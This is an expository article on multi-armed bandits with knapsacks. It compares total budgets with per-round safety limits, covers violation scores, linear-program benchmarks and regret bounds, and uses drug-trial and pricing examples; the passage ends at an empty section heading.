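# Bandits with knapsacks: total budgets compared with per-round safety limits

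## Bandit problems and the costs of learning

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice, in which a learner finds out which actions bring the best rewards by trying them. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out at different rates. The model dates from 1933, and its original application, according to Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), was the design of medical trials that produce useful data while harming patients as little as possible. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements, and shops use them to set prices.

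In many of these settings, an action can earn a reward but also do damage, such as using up stock or money or making a patient ill. Someone who wants to limit the damage can cap the total over the whole run or set a limit for every round. A cap of B over T rounds averages B/T per round, but a learner can stay under that cap and still do a great deal of harm early on. A learner that must stay within B/T in every round may have to give up reward that the total cap would have allowed.

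### The basic model

In each of T rounds, the learner plays one of K arms (the available actions) and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own reward distribution, with a mean that the learner does not know at the start. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it played, which is called bandit feedback. For example, a news site that shows a reader one headline learns whether the reader clicked on it, but not whether another headline would have done better. The learner therefore has to use some rounds to try arms that may be bad (exploration), and wants to use the rest to play the arm that looks best so far (exploitation).

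The usual measure of success is regret, the total reward of a comparator strategy minus the learner's total. In the basic model, the comparator plays the arm with the highest mean reward in every round. If the best arm has a mean reward of 0.7 and the learner spends 300 rounds on an arm with a mean of 0.5, those rounds add 60 to its expected regret. Some regret is unavoidable, so the important question is how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

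### Confidence intervals and the √T standard

The average reward from n plays of an arm estimates the arm's true mean. Slivkins's textbook puts a confidence interval of radius √(2 ln T / n) around this average, wide enough that the true mean almost certainly lies inside. Halving the radius takes four times as many plays. For T = 10,000 rounds, the radius is 0.43 after 100 plays, 0.21 after 400 and 0.11 after 1,600.

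A simple learner with two arms, whose means are 0.7 and 0.5, alternates between them until one confidence interval lies wholly below the other, then drops the worse arm for good. If the sample averages equal the true means, the intervals separate once their radius falls below 0.1. With ten thousand rounds, this happens after about 1,850 plays of each arm, and the plays of the worse arm add about 370 to the regret. With a million rounds, the same learner's regret is about 550. For a fixed gap between the arms, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T.

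Nobody knows the gap in advance. If it is tiny, say 0.01, the learner never tells the arms apart in 10,000 rounds, but its regret is only 50. The worst gap is intermediate, about 0.12, where the intervals separate just as the rounds end and regret reaches about 600. Over a million rounds, the worst-case regret is about 7,400. A hundredfold increase in rounds therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by about twelve. The square root of a hundred accounts for a factor of ten, and a logarithmic factor accounts for the rest.

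Telling a fair coin from one with a slight bias ε takes on the order of 1/ε² flips. Slivkins uses this to show that every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times √(KT) on some instance. Alternate-and-eliminate comes within a logarithmic factor of that lower bound. A simpler plan, which tries each arm a preset number of times and then commits to one, has a weaker regret guarantee of about T^(2/3). Regret of order √T is therefore commonly treated as the standard.

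UCB1, another algorithm that meets the standard, works by optimism. It values each arm at the upper end of its confidence interval and plays the arm with the highest value. That value can be high because the arm's average is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and either is a decent reason to play it.

### Two demands on cost

Now suppose each play also returns a cost that, like the reward, is random, lies between 0 and 1, and has an unknown mean. (There may be several costs, one for each of m resources, but one is enough for now.) One possible constraint is that the total cost over all T rounds stay within a budget B. Another is that the cost in each round stay within a threshold α, where "the cost" may mean an arm's average cost or the cost that actually occurs. Setting α = B/T makes the two constraints comparable. Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards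 and convex knapsacks*, call constraints "global" if they tie together decisions across time and "local" if they concern a single step.

A total budget suits a shop with 200 jackets and 1,000 customers who arrive one at a time. Each arm is a price, and a sale at price p brings a reward of p and uses up one jacket. The average allowance is α = 0.2 jackets per customer. If 60 of the first 100 customers buy, the shop has been selling at three times that rate, but it can raise the price later to slow sales. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025) make the general point in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* that a policy can meet a total budget even if its early consumption runs above the average rate. A per-round limit at α would rule out every price at which more than one customer in five buys, without benefiting anybody.

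Unlike in the ordinary bandit problem, exploration uses up the shop's stock. If the shop plans to test ten prices on 100 customers each and half the customers buy, it runs out of jackets after 400 customers and can't use what it has learned. A round spent on learning can reduce revenue both in that round and later, when the jacket it sold is no longer available.

A total budget is less suitable for drug trials because it can permit injuries that a per-patient limit would prevent. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, give an example with two arms. One has mean reward 1/2 and no risk, and the other has mean reward 1 and mean risk 1. These can be read as a mild drug that cures half the patients and a harsh drug that cures everyone but also injures everyone. With 1,000 patients and a tolerated risk of α = 0.1, the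 total budget is 100 injuries. The best plan under that budget gives the harsh drug to 100 patients and the mild one to 900, for 550 cures. A limit on the risk of each patient's treatment rules out the harsh drug, leaving 500 cures. The total budget therefore allows 50 more cures but injures 100 patients, who are not helped by the total staying within the limit. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety in such a trial has to hold for each patient.

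*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) describes a related trial in which a scientist knows a low safe dose of each drug, but the drugs may work only at higher doses. To learn anything, the scientist has to raise the doses while keeping the participants safe.

Elumar and colleagues list side effects in clinical trials among the costs that a limit on the running average could control, provided that participants join at a steady rate. Chen and colleagues object that such a limit lets one patient's mild reaction offset another's severe one. Mathematics cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether harms to different people may offset each other.

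### Mixed policies and the null arm

In an ordinary bandit problem, the best policy is to play one arm in every round, but with budgets a mix of arms is often better. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two arms that each give a reward of 1 per play. Each play of arm 1 uses one unit of resource A, each play of arm 2 uses one unit of resource B, and there are 50 units of each resource. Playing only one arm earns a total of 50, while alternating earns 100. Choosing the arm by a fair coin toss in every round does almost as well as alternating.

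The coin is an example of a mixed policy, a probability distribution over arms from which the learner draws the arm it plays. Learning under a budget is largely a search for the right mixed policy, and there are far more mixed policies than arms. A mixed policy can meet a safety limit on average while still playing risky arms. In the drug trial, a policy that gives each patient the harsh drug with probability 0.1 has an expected risk of exactly 0.1 in every round, so it satisfies a per-round limit on expected risk, but about 100 patients still get the harsh drug.

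Most models also include a null arm, which has zero reward and zero cost and lets the learner skip any round. In the shop it is a price so high that nobody buys, and in a trial it might be a placebo. The null arm guarantees that at least one choice respects the limit. It also lets the learner use high-cost arms under a budget. With α = 0.2, for example, the learner can play an arm of mean cost 0.5 in 40 percent of rounds and skip the rest.

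### What the learner may assume

All the settings so far have been stochastic, meaning that each arm keeps the same distribution of rewards and costs in every round. In an adversarial environment, the rewards and costs can form any sequence, including one that an opponent might pick to make the algorithm perform badly. Researchers make this assumption even when there is no real opponent, because they want guarantees that hold when the future does not resemble the past. Some models fall in between, such as those in which an arm's reward can change only slightly from one round to the next.

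Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* that budgets make the adversarial case much harder because the learner must decide how much to save for a future it cannot predict. For example, a shop that has sold half its jackets by the end of a mild October cannot tell from its sales records whether November will be cold.

A learner can also treat uncertain costs optimistically or pessimistically. Suppose T = 10,000 and α = 0.2, and an arm has shown an average cost of 0.3 over 400 plays. By the formula above, its true mean cost lies between 0.09 and 0.51. An optimistic learner uses the lower end, which is below α, and keeps the arm available, while a pessimistic learner uses the upper end, which is above α, and avoids it.

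If the true mean is 0.3, the optimist needs about 1,850 plays to rule the arm out, and every one of those plays is over the limit. The pessimist avoids this but has trouble getting started, because the interval of an untried arm runs from 0 to 1 and so no new arm looks safe. Even an arm with a true mean of 0.1 needs about 1,850 plays before its upper end drops below 0.2, and a learner that plays only arms that already look safe can't make them. Pessimistic methods therefore usually begin from an arm already known to be safe, such as the low dose in the trial above, and use the gap between its mean and the limit to explore. Both kinds of learner are normally optimistic about rewards. Chen and colleagues call their approach "doubly optimistic" because it takes the favourable end of the interval for both reward and risk.

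### Where bandits with knapsacks came from

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced the general model of bandits under total budgets. The classic knapsack problem is to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. In the bandit version, the arms are the items, and the learner doesn't know their value or size until it tries them. Each resource has a budget. Time is also a resource, and every round uses the same amount of it.

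Researchers had until then studied several such problems one by one. Work on pricing a limited stock goes back at least to Besbes and Zeevi in 2009, and papers on buying with a fixed sum and on bidding with one followed within a few years. Research on choosing pay-per-click advertisements had begun in 2007, at first without budgets. In the new model these all became the same problem with different entries:

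| Problem | Arm | If the deal goes through: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a limited stock | price p | p | 1 item |
| Hiring for small tasks with a fixed sum | price offered, p | 1 task done | p |
| Showing pay-per-click ads for an advertiser with a budget | advertisement | the advertiser's payment | the same payment |
| Bidding in repeated auctions with a fixed sum | bid | 1 item won | price paid |

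If the deal falls through, reward and cost are both zero and only the round is gone.

The 2013 model has hard budgets, so play stops as soon as the total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget. A stock of 200 jackets is a hard budget because the shop cannot sell a 201st. The following year, Agrawal and Devanur added a soft version, in which play continues to the end and the analysis tracks overspending as a second kind of regret alongside the loss of reward. This version suits a spending target that a firm may miss by a little.

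In all four problems in the table, the cost is money or goods, and the order in which the learner spends them harms nobody. Badanidiyuru and colleagues mention medical experiments in their introduction, but the budget there covers the cost of treatment materials and does not include harm to patients.

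## Five ways to limit cost, from a total budget to every outcome

If the cost is harm to people, when it happens and whom it affects may matter. Besides total budgets, researchers have therefore studied limits that must hold in every round, not just at the end.

In round t, the learner chooses a mixed policy x_t, draws an arm a_t from it and incurs a cost C_t. The mean cost of arm a is c(a). The mean cost c(x) of a mixed policy x is the average of the arms' mean costs, weighted by the probability of each arm under x.

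| Limit | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Total budget | C_1 + … + C_T ≤ αT |
| Running budget | C_1 + … + C_t ≤ αt, for every t |
| Per-round policy limit | c(x_t) ≤ α, for every t |
| Per-round action limit | c(a_t) ≤ α, for every t |
| Realized-cost limit | P(C_t ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, for every t |

Here δ is the probability of a bad outcome that the designer will tolerate, such as 0.05. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own threshold and must meet the requirement separately.

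### What each limit is for

Badanidiyuru and colleagues use a hard budget that ends play when the learner overspends. They also mention a version in which the learner may choose only arms that cannot possibly overspend in the current round. The two versions differ by at most one unit of each resource, which hardly matters if the budget is large.

A running budget suits a resource that arrives at a steady rate. Elumar and colleagues give the example of a satellite whose solar panels charge a battery. The satellite can save energy for a demanding task, but it can't use energy it has not yet collected. Similarly, a learner with a running budget can spend only what remains of αt.

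Under either kind of budget, whether the learner may play an arm depends on what it has spent so far. The other three limits apply regardless of past spending. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) call such limits "stage-wise" in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, and give the example of a company that sends notifications through its app. A notification may bring a customer back or annoy them into turning notifications off. A stage-wise limit caps the risk of the second outcome for each notification, however few customers the company has lost so far.

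Pacchiano and colleagues study both the action limit and the policy limit. They relax the action limit to the policy limit because limiting every action often makes a learner too cautious. When playing one arm gives no information about another, they consider the problem impossible to solve under the action limit, since the learner could never safely try a new arm. Under the policy limit, if one arm is known to have zero cost and no cost can exceed 1, the learner can play an untested arm with probability 0.2 and the zero-cost arm otherwise, which guarantees that c(x) is at most 0.2.

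Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) argue in *Safety by Design* that even the action limit can be too weak, because it limits only averages. A larger dose of a drug may make reactions less predictable as well as worse on average. Suppose that the toxicity of a full dose is normally distributed across patients, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a smaller dose reduces both numbers in proportion. With α = 0.2, the full dose meets the action limit, but half the patients have toxicity above 0.2. To reduce that share to 5 percent, a doctor would have to cut the dose to about 55 percent of the full dose.

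In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, a learner that limited only the expected cost exceeded the threshold in 13 to 24 percent of rounds, depending on the threshold. Their algorithm, which limits the realized cost, exceeded it in 0.02 percent. The first learner was not designed to control individual outcomes, so the gap reflects the different limits, not the quality of the algorithms.

### Which limits imply which

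The two drugs from Chen and colleagues make the limits easy to compare. Arm A is the mild drug (mean reward 1/2, no cost), and arm B is the harsh one (reward 1, cost 1). From here on, α is 0.2 and there are 10,000 rounds, so the total budget is 2,000.

In expectation, the first four limits in the table are nested, with each one implying those above it:

- The action limit implies the policy limit, because if every arm that the learner might draw has a mean cost of at most α, so does any mix of them.
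- The policy limit implies the running budget, because if every policy has a mean cost of at most α, the expected total after t rounds is at most αt.
- The running budget implies the total budget, which is the same requirement at t = T alone.

None of these implications works in reverse. A learner that plays B in the first 2,000 rounds and A afterwards meets the total budget but breaks the running budget in round 1. A learner that repeatedly plays A four times and then B once meets the running budget but breaks the policy limit in every fifth round, when its policy has a mean cost of 1. A learner that plays B with probability 0.2 in every round meets the policy limit but breaks the action limit whenever it draws B.

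In *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) compare the same four limits. They study the running budget in expectation, which is stricter than a total budget and looser than the action limit. They consider it most like the policy limit, because once a learner has settled on a policy, its average cost over many rounds comes close to the policy's mean cost.

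Actual costs can still exceed a budget that holds in expectation. If the learner plays B with probability 0.2 in each of 10,000 rounds, its total cost has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 40. It overspends in about half of all runs, and by more than 80 in about one run in forty. This overshoot grows with the square root of T, so over a million rounds the standard deviation is 400.

The action limit doesn't prevent this. An arm that costs 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise has a mean cost exactly at the limit, and its total varies just as much. It can also break a running budget in round 1, by costing 1 when only 0.2 is available. Elumar and colleagues require the running budget to hold for realized costs, so their learner sometimes has to skip a round even if every arm is safe on average.

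The realized-cost limit does not fit into this order. With δ = 0.05, an arm whose cost is 1 on 15 percent of plays and 0 on the rest breaks the realized-cost limit, although its mean cost of 0.15 meets the action limit. An arm whose cost is 0.2 on 95 percent of plays and 1 on the rest meets the realized-cost limit, but its mean cost of 0.24 exceeds the action limit.

The realized-cost limit restricts how often costs exceed the threshold but not by how much. If costs are at most 1, this matters little, because the mean can exceed α by at most δ(1 − α), which is 0.04 here. If costs have no upper bound, rare but very large costs can make the mean arbitrarily high without breaking the limit.

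The tolerance δ also applies to each round separately. With δ = 0.05, a learner can have about 500 bad outcomes in 10,000 rounds and still meet the limit. To be 95 percent sure that none occur, the designer would have to set δ to about five in a million.

### What each limit costs in reward

If the learner already knew both arms' means, its best play under each limit would be as follows.

| Limit | Best play | Plays of B | Expected reward |
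|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | B 2,000 times, A otherwise, in any order | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Running budget | A four times, then B, repeatedly | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Per-round policy limit | B with probability 0.2 in every round | about 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Per-round action limit | A in every round | 0 | 5,000 |
| Realized-cost limit, δ = 0.05 | B with probability 0.05 in every round | about 500 | 5,250 |

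The last row counts the learner's own random choice of arm as part of the probability of a bad outcome, as Dragazis and Pacchiano do. If the requirement must instead hold for whichever arm the learner draws, the learner can never choose B, and the reward falls to 5,000.

The total budget, the running budget and the policy limit all give the same reward and the same number of harsh treatments, so Chen and colleagues' objection to a total budget in clinical trials applies to all three. A running budget spreads the harsh treatments evenly over the trial, and a policy limit assigns them at random. The action limit prevents all 2,000 harsh treatments but lowers the reward by 1,000.

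The first three rewards are equal because, as long as the arms' distributions stay the same, a learner can earn as much in expectation by repeating one well-chosen mixed policy as by any other strategy within the total budget. Elumar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use this when they measure the regret of learners with a running budget against an upper bound on what a learner could earn under the looser total budget. A learner with a running budget can't exceed that bound in expectation, so if anything their regret figures are too high.

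### Three scores for breaking a limit

A learner that doesn't yet know the costs will often miss a limit, so researchers also measure by how much. Three scores are common:

- Signed violation is the sum of c(x_t) − α over all rounds.
- Positive violation is the sum of max(0, c(x_t) − α) over all rounds.
- The number of unsafe plays is the number of rounds in which c(a_t) > α.

The best way to play under the total budget is to play B 2,000 times and A 8,000 times. Each play of B is 0.8 over the limit and each play of A is 0.2 under it, so the signed violation is 2,000 × 0.8 − 8,000 × 0.2 = 0. The positive violation is 1,600, because the plays of A no longer offset the plays of B. The number of unsafe plays is 2,000.

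Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe how methods for total budgets can "bank" low costs in some rounds and "spend" them later. The high costs can also come first. If the learner plays B in the first 2,000 rounds, its signed violation climbs to 1,600 and then falls by 0.2 per round, reaching zero in the last round. The final score shows no violation, even though the learner is over the running budget for 9,999 of the 10,000 rounds. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) recommends positive violation instead, because a learner can't reduce it by playing very safely after a bad start.

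Small violations can cancel out too. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, consider a policy whose mean cost alternates between slightly above and slightly below the limit. If the mean cost is always 0.1 from the limit, the cumulative signed violation never exceeds 0.1, but the cumulative positive violation reaches 500 after 10,000 rounds.

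A formula that sets negative terms to zero may still let costs cancel out, depending on when it does so. Liu and colleagues add up each kind of cost over all the rounds so far, then replace negative totals with zero. This prevents one kind of cost from offsetting another, but a safe round can still offset an unsafe one. By their measure, the best play under the total budget has a final violation of zero.

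Two learners can also have the same positive violation but very different numbers of unsafe plays, because only positive violation depends on how unsafe each play is. Suppose one learner plays an arm with a mean cost of 0.21 in all 10,000 rounds, while another plays B 125 times and A otherwise. Both have a positive violation of 100, but the first makes 10,000 unsafe plays and the second makes 125. Chen and colleagues accept that a few patients may suffer slightly more nausea than intended if this helps find a good drug, so their penalty grows with the size of the excess. They also bound the number of unsafe plays.

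Regret can also cancel across rounds. Suppose the comparator plays A in every round and earns 5,000. A learner that plays B 2,000 times, A 6,000 times and the null arm 2,000 times also earns 5,000, so its regret is zero even though it wasted 2,000 rounds. Gangrade and Saligrama set negative regret to zero in each round, so that extra reward from unsafe arms can't offset wasted rounds. Under their measure, this learner's regret is 1,000. Pandit and colleagues bound a similar quantity.

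Positive violation can also define hard and soft versions of a per-round limit. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) uses both versions for the policy limit. The hard version requires the learner to meet the limit in every round with high probability, which makes the positive violation zero. The soft version requires only that the positive violation grow more slowly than T. If it grows like √T, the total rises from about 100 after 10,000 rounds to about 1,000 after a million, while the average per round falls from about 0.01 to 0.001. Only the hard version requires the learner to know a safe starting point in advance.

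### Scoring policies or scoring arms

For a randomizing learner, the positive violation depends on whether the formula uses the policy's mean cost or the drawn arm's mean cost. If the learner plays B with probability 0.2 in every round, the policy's mean cost is 0.2, so its positive violation is zero. If the formula uses the drawn arm's mean cost, each of the roughly 2,000 plays of B adds 0.8, for a total of about 1,600. The average is about 0.16 per round, however long the learner plays.

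Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, point out that the best policy often has to mix arms that are over the limit with arms that are under it. If the score used the arms actually drawn, even a learner that played the best mixed policy in every round would have a positive violation proportional to T. No learner could then match that policy's reward and also have a small violation. Stradi and colleagues therefore score the policy, and they define their comparator the same way.

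This makes a low score achievable but less informative about harm. A positive violation of zero is possible even with 2,000 harsh treatments. As Stradi and colleagues note, though, it implies that the signed sum of the realized costs stays below about √T, so the total cost can't run far over budget.

Pandit and colleagues describe the same gap in general terms. Setting negative terms to zero for each arm and then averaging over the policy never gives a smaller number than averaging first and then setting a negative result to zero. For the policy that plays B with probability 0.2, the first method gives 0.16 and the second gives 0. They regard the arm-by-arm version as a different and more pessimistic constraint.

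Scoring arms works well if the comparator is also a single arm. Chen and colleagues compare their learner with the best safe arm, A, which has no violation under any of the three scores. A learner may then be able to keep both its regret and its unsafe plays low, but its target reward is 5,000 rather than 6,000.

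## The best budgeted play as a linear program, and how close learning gets

The best play under a total budget can depend on how much of the budget is left and how many rounds remain. A shop with ten jackets left should charge more if a hundred customers are still to come than if only five are. Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that any efficient algorithm can compute the best adaptive policy in general, even with full knowledge of every arm's distribution. They therefore measure a learner against a slightly higher target that is easy to compute.

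### The benchmark

The target comes from a linear program, which is a problem of maximizing one weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Let x(a) be the share of rounds that go to arm a, r(a) the arm's mean reward and c_i(a) its mean use of resource i. The program is:

- maximize Σ x(a) r(a)
- subject to Σ x(a) c_i(a) ≤ α for each of the m resources
- where the shares x(a) are at least 0 and add up to 1.

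If the budgets differ, rescaling the units of each resource makes them equal. The program treats every play as if it brought exactly the arm's mean reward and mean cost. Multiplying the program's maximum by T gives the target for the whole run.

Suppose the shop with 200 jackets and 1,000 customers can charge $10 or $100. Everyone would pay $10, but only 2 percent would pay $100. At a fixed price of $10, the first 200 customers buy the whole stock for $2,000. At $100, about 20 customers buy, which also brings in about $2,000 and leaves 180 jackets unsold. The program's solution is to offer $10 to 18.4 percent of customers and $100 to the rest. The low price then sells about 184 jackets for $1,840 and the high price sells about 16 for $1,630, for a total of about $3,470.

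The mix earns 1.7 times as much as either fixed price because it sells nearly all the stock while still charging $100 to most of the customers who would pay it. This is a small version of an example from Badanidiyuru and colleagues, in which the ratio approaches two as the number of customers grows relative to the stock and the low price falls further below the high one. With 10,000 customers, of whom 0.2 percent would pay $100, the ratio is already 1.9. A single arm can do even worse when there are more resources. The earlier example of two arms that use up different resources extends to m arms, where rotating among them earns m times as much as playing only one.

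### Why no policy can beat it

Slivkins proves that the program's value is an upper limit by counting plays. For any policy that stays within the budget, let n(a) be the expected number of times it plays arm a, counting any rounds after it stops as plays of the null arm. The policy may choose arms based on earlier results, but the result of each play depends only on the arm. The policy's expected total reward is therefore Σ n(a) r(a), and its expected use of resource i is Σ n(a) c_i(a).

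The policy never uses more than B of any resource, so its expected use is at most B. Dividing by T shows that the shares n(a)/T meet every constraint of the program. The policy's expected reward is therefore at most T times the program's maximum.

Even a shop that knows its customers perfectly will usually fall a little short of this limit. If it draws each customer's price from the best mix, it sells 200 jackets on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. In roughly half of runs it sells out early, and on average it misses the last 25 customers, which costs about $90. It could recover some of that by adjusting the mix as the stock runs down.

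With m resources, a best mix never needs more than m + 1 arms. Suppose a mix uses more. The total probability and the average use of each resource give m + 1 sums to hold fixed. Because the mix has more weights than there are sums, some shift of weight among its arms leaves every sum unchanged. The reward changes at a constant rate along this shift, so either the shift or its reverse does not lower the reward. Moving far enough in that direction brings some arm's weight to zero, and repeating the argument leaves at most m + 1 arms.

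The shop has one resource besides time, so two prices are enough even if it can choose among hundreds. The null arm, which does nothing, counts as one of the m + 1 arms. With one resource, the best policy plays a single arm in every round, alternates between an ordinary arm and the null arm, or mixes two ordinary arms.

### Solving the program with optimistic estimates

A learner doesn't know the mean rewards and costs, but it can solve the program with estimates and solve it again as the data improve. Agrawal and Devanur proposed an algorithm of this kind in 2014. In Slivkins's version, it works as follows:

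1. Replace the budget B with a smaller one, B′ = (1 − ε)B, where ε is of order √(K/B).
2. Play every arm once.
3. In each later round, compute confidence intervals for every arm's mean reward and mean costs. Enter the upper end of each reward interval and the lower end of each cost interval into the program.
4. Solve the program with the limit B′/T. The solution is a mixed policy.
5. Draw an arm from this policy, play it and record the result. Return to step 3 unless the rounds or the budget have run out.

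Suppose α is 0.2 and an arm's mean cost lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If we ignore the small reduction in step 1, the program uses 0.2 as the cost, so the learner may play the arm in every round. If the true mean is 0.4, playing it every round spends the budget at twice the sustainable rate. But each play narrows the interval. Once the lower end reaches 0.35, the program allows the arm in at most 57 percent of rounds.

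This optimism keeps the learner from overlooking the best mix. As long as the true means lie within their intervals, the best mix for the reduced budget meets the program's limits, and its estimated reward is at least its true reward. The policy the learner picks must have an estimated reward at least as high. Its true reward can fall below that estimate by at most about the width of the intervals of the arms it uses, and playing those arms narrows the intervals.

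Reducing the budget leaves a reserve against bad luck and underestimated costs. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) gives an explicit formula for the reserve's size. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 2,000, the reserve is about 65 percent of the budget. For a budget of 100, the reserve would exceed the whole budget. The formula is designed to make a proof work, and a practical version would need a much smaller reserve.

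Badanidiyuru and colleagues have another algorithm that keeps every mixed policy that could still be the best, given the data. For each arm in turn, it picks a remaining policy that plays that arm about as often as possible. This explores thoroughly without using policies that are clearly bad, but nobody has found an efficient way to do this search in general. A third approach puts a penalty on using each resource and avoids solving the program.

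### The price of not knowing

Let OPT be the expected total reward of the best adaptive policy. Badanidiyuru and colleagues show that a learner can keep its regret to the order of

√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B),

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a matching lower bound. For any number of arms, smallest budget and value of OPT, every algorithm has regret of at least this order on some problem, unless the formula exceeds OPT, in which case the learner may lose a constant fraction of OPT.

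The first term is the reward lost from not knowing the arms' mean rewards. In an ordinary bandit problem, estimation errors add up to about √(KT). Arms that rarely give a reward have less variable rewards, so their means are easier to estimate, and a more careful calculation replaces T with OPT. The lower bound for this term comes from ordinary bandit problems in which no arm uses any resource.

The second term arises because the learner doesn't know the costs in advance. Errors in the cost estimates add up to about √(KB) units of a resource. The best policy earns an average of OPT/B per unit of budget, so wasting √(KB) units can reduce the reward by about OPT/B × √(KB), which equals OPT·√(K/B).

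To show that this loss is unavoidable, Badanidiyuru and colleagues construct a problem in which every arm always gives a reward of 1. Each play uses either one unit of the resource or none. One arm uses a unit with probability p − ε, and every other arm does so with the slightly higher probability p. The learner only has to find the arm that uses less of the resource on average, because playing it makes the budget last longer.

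Telling the two probabilities apart takes about p/ε² plays of each arm. The budget lasts for about B/p plays in total, or B/(pK) per arm. If the relative saving, ε/p, is below about √(K/B), the budget therefore runs out before the learner can reliably tell which arm uses less of it. With two arms, that threshold is about 3 percent for a budget of 2,000 and 14 percent for a budget of 100.

The table gives the formula's value for K = 2 and T = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first two rows are for a problem where the best policy earns 5,000. The last two are for a seller who could sell the entire stock at the highest price, 1, so OPT equals B.

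| Budget B | OPT | √(K·OPT) | OPT·√(K/B) | Sum as a share of OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 158 | 5% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 100 | 707 | 16% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 63 | 63 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 14 | 14 | 28% |

The second term is larger than the first whenever the best policy earns more than 1 per unit of budget. Learning is especially hard when a small budget supports a large reward, because each wasted unit forfeits a lot of reward. If every budget and the number of rounds grow a hundredfold, regret grows only tenfold, so regret as a share of OPT falls by a factor of ten.

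These figures are for the hardest problems of each size, and many problems are easier. In the two-drug trial with a budget of 100, for example, the best policy earns 5,050, and a learner that used only the mild drug would earn just 50 less.

The formula also assumes a fixed list of arms, whereas a shop can charge any price. A longer price list comes closer to the ideal price but takes more jackets to test. By balancing the two, Badanidiyuru and colleagues get regret of order B^(2/3) for selling a limited stock, which matches a known lower bound. For the simplest advertising problem, with one advertiser and a fixed list of ads, they get regret of order √B. With B = 200, B^(2/3) is about 34 and √B is about 14.

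### When regret grows only logarithmically

In an ordinary bandit problem, regret grows with the logarithm of T if the best arm has a clear lead. Flajolet and Jaillet (2015), in *Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks*, looked for budgeted problems with the same property and found four kinds:

- problems with one limited resource and no limit on time, where the best policy is simply to play the arm with the highest ratio of reward to cost
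- problems with any number of resources, if every arm's costs are fixed amounts
- problems with a time limit and one resource whose use is random, under a condition that rules out certain borderline cases
- problems with many resources whose use is random, under a stronger condition of the same type.

Flajolet and Jaillet's bound is of order K^C · ln(B)/Δ, where C is the number of limited resources, including time if limited, and Δ measures how far the best choice is ahead of the alternatives. For a shop with limited stock and a limited number of customers, C is 2, so ten times as many prices would make the bound a hundred times larger. They suspect that the true dependence on K is only linear, at least in some cases.

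Sankararaman and Slivkins get a linear dependence when there is only one resource besides time and the best policy uses a single arm, apart from the null arm. They use a version of the optimistic algorithm that draws again whenever the null arm comes up. The learner doesn't have to know whether the conditions hold, and if the conditions fail, the worst-case guarantee above still holds.

For problems with budgets, Sankararaman and Slivkins assign a value to each unit of the resource and, if rounds are scarce, to each round. They choose these values so that no arm's reward exceeds the total value of what the arm uses, and the best arm's reward equals it. An arm's gap is the amount by which its reward falls short of that total.

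With a budget of α = 0.2 units of the resource per round, consider two arms. Arm P has a mean reward of 0.5 and uses 0.4 units per play on average, and arm Q averages 0.6 for both. The best policy plays P in half the rounds and skips the others, for an average reward of 0.25 per round. Since it already skips rounds, an extra round is worth nothing, while an extra unit of the resource is worth 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. A play of Q earns more than a play of P, but it uses resources worth 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 to earn 0.6, so Q is the worse arm, with a gap of 0.15.

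Sankararaman and Slivkins show that the learner plays an inferior arm only about log T/gap² times. Each of those plays loses about the gap, so the total loss is about log T/gap if the best arm's mean cost isn't too close to α. Otherwise, their bound grows with 1/gap². Because the constant is 48, the logarithmic guarantee is useful only in long runs. For P and Q, the bound is about 3,500 over 10,000 rounds, which is more than the 2,500 that the best policy could earn. Over a million rounds, it is about 5,000 out of 250,000.

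Sankararaman and Slivkins prove that regret of order √T is generally unavoidable if either condition fails. They start from a wide range of problems with two ordinary arms and construct pairs of problems whose mean rewards and costs differ by only about 1/√T. Every algorithm has regret of order √T on at least one problem in each pair.

Mixing makes learning harder because even a small error in an estimated cost changes the right weights. When one arm is clearly best, a small error in an estimate doesn't change which arm that is. Even after T rounds, the learner knows a mean cost only to within about 1/√T, and weights that are off by that much in every round can reduce total reward by about √T. The shop that should mix $10 and $100 has this problem.

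Flajolet and Jaillet's results seem to allow logarithmic regret in some of the cases that this lower bound covers. Both can be right only if Flajolet and Jaillet's conditions exclude the paired problems or their constants become very large on those problems. Sankararaman and Slivkins argue that the earlier definition of Δ already assumes a single best arm. They also object that the earlier algorithm requires as input a property of the problem that a learner wouldn't normally know, and that its bound grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest mean cost.

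### Regret in individual rounds

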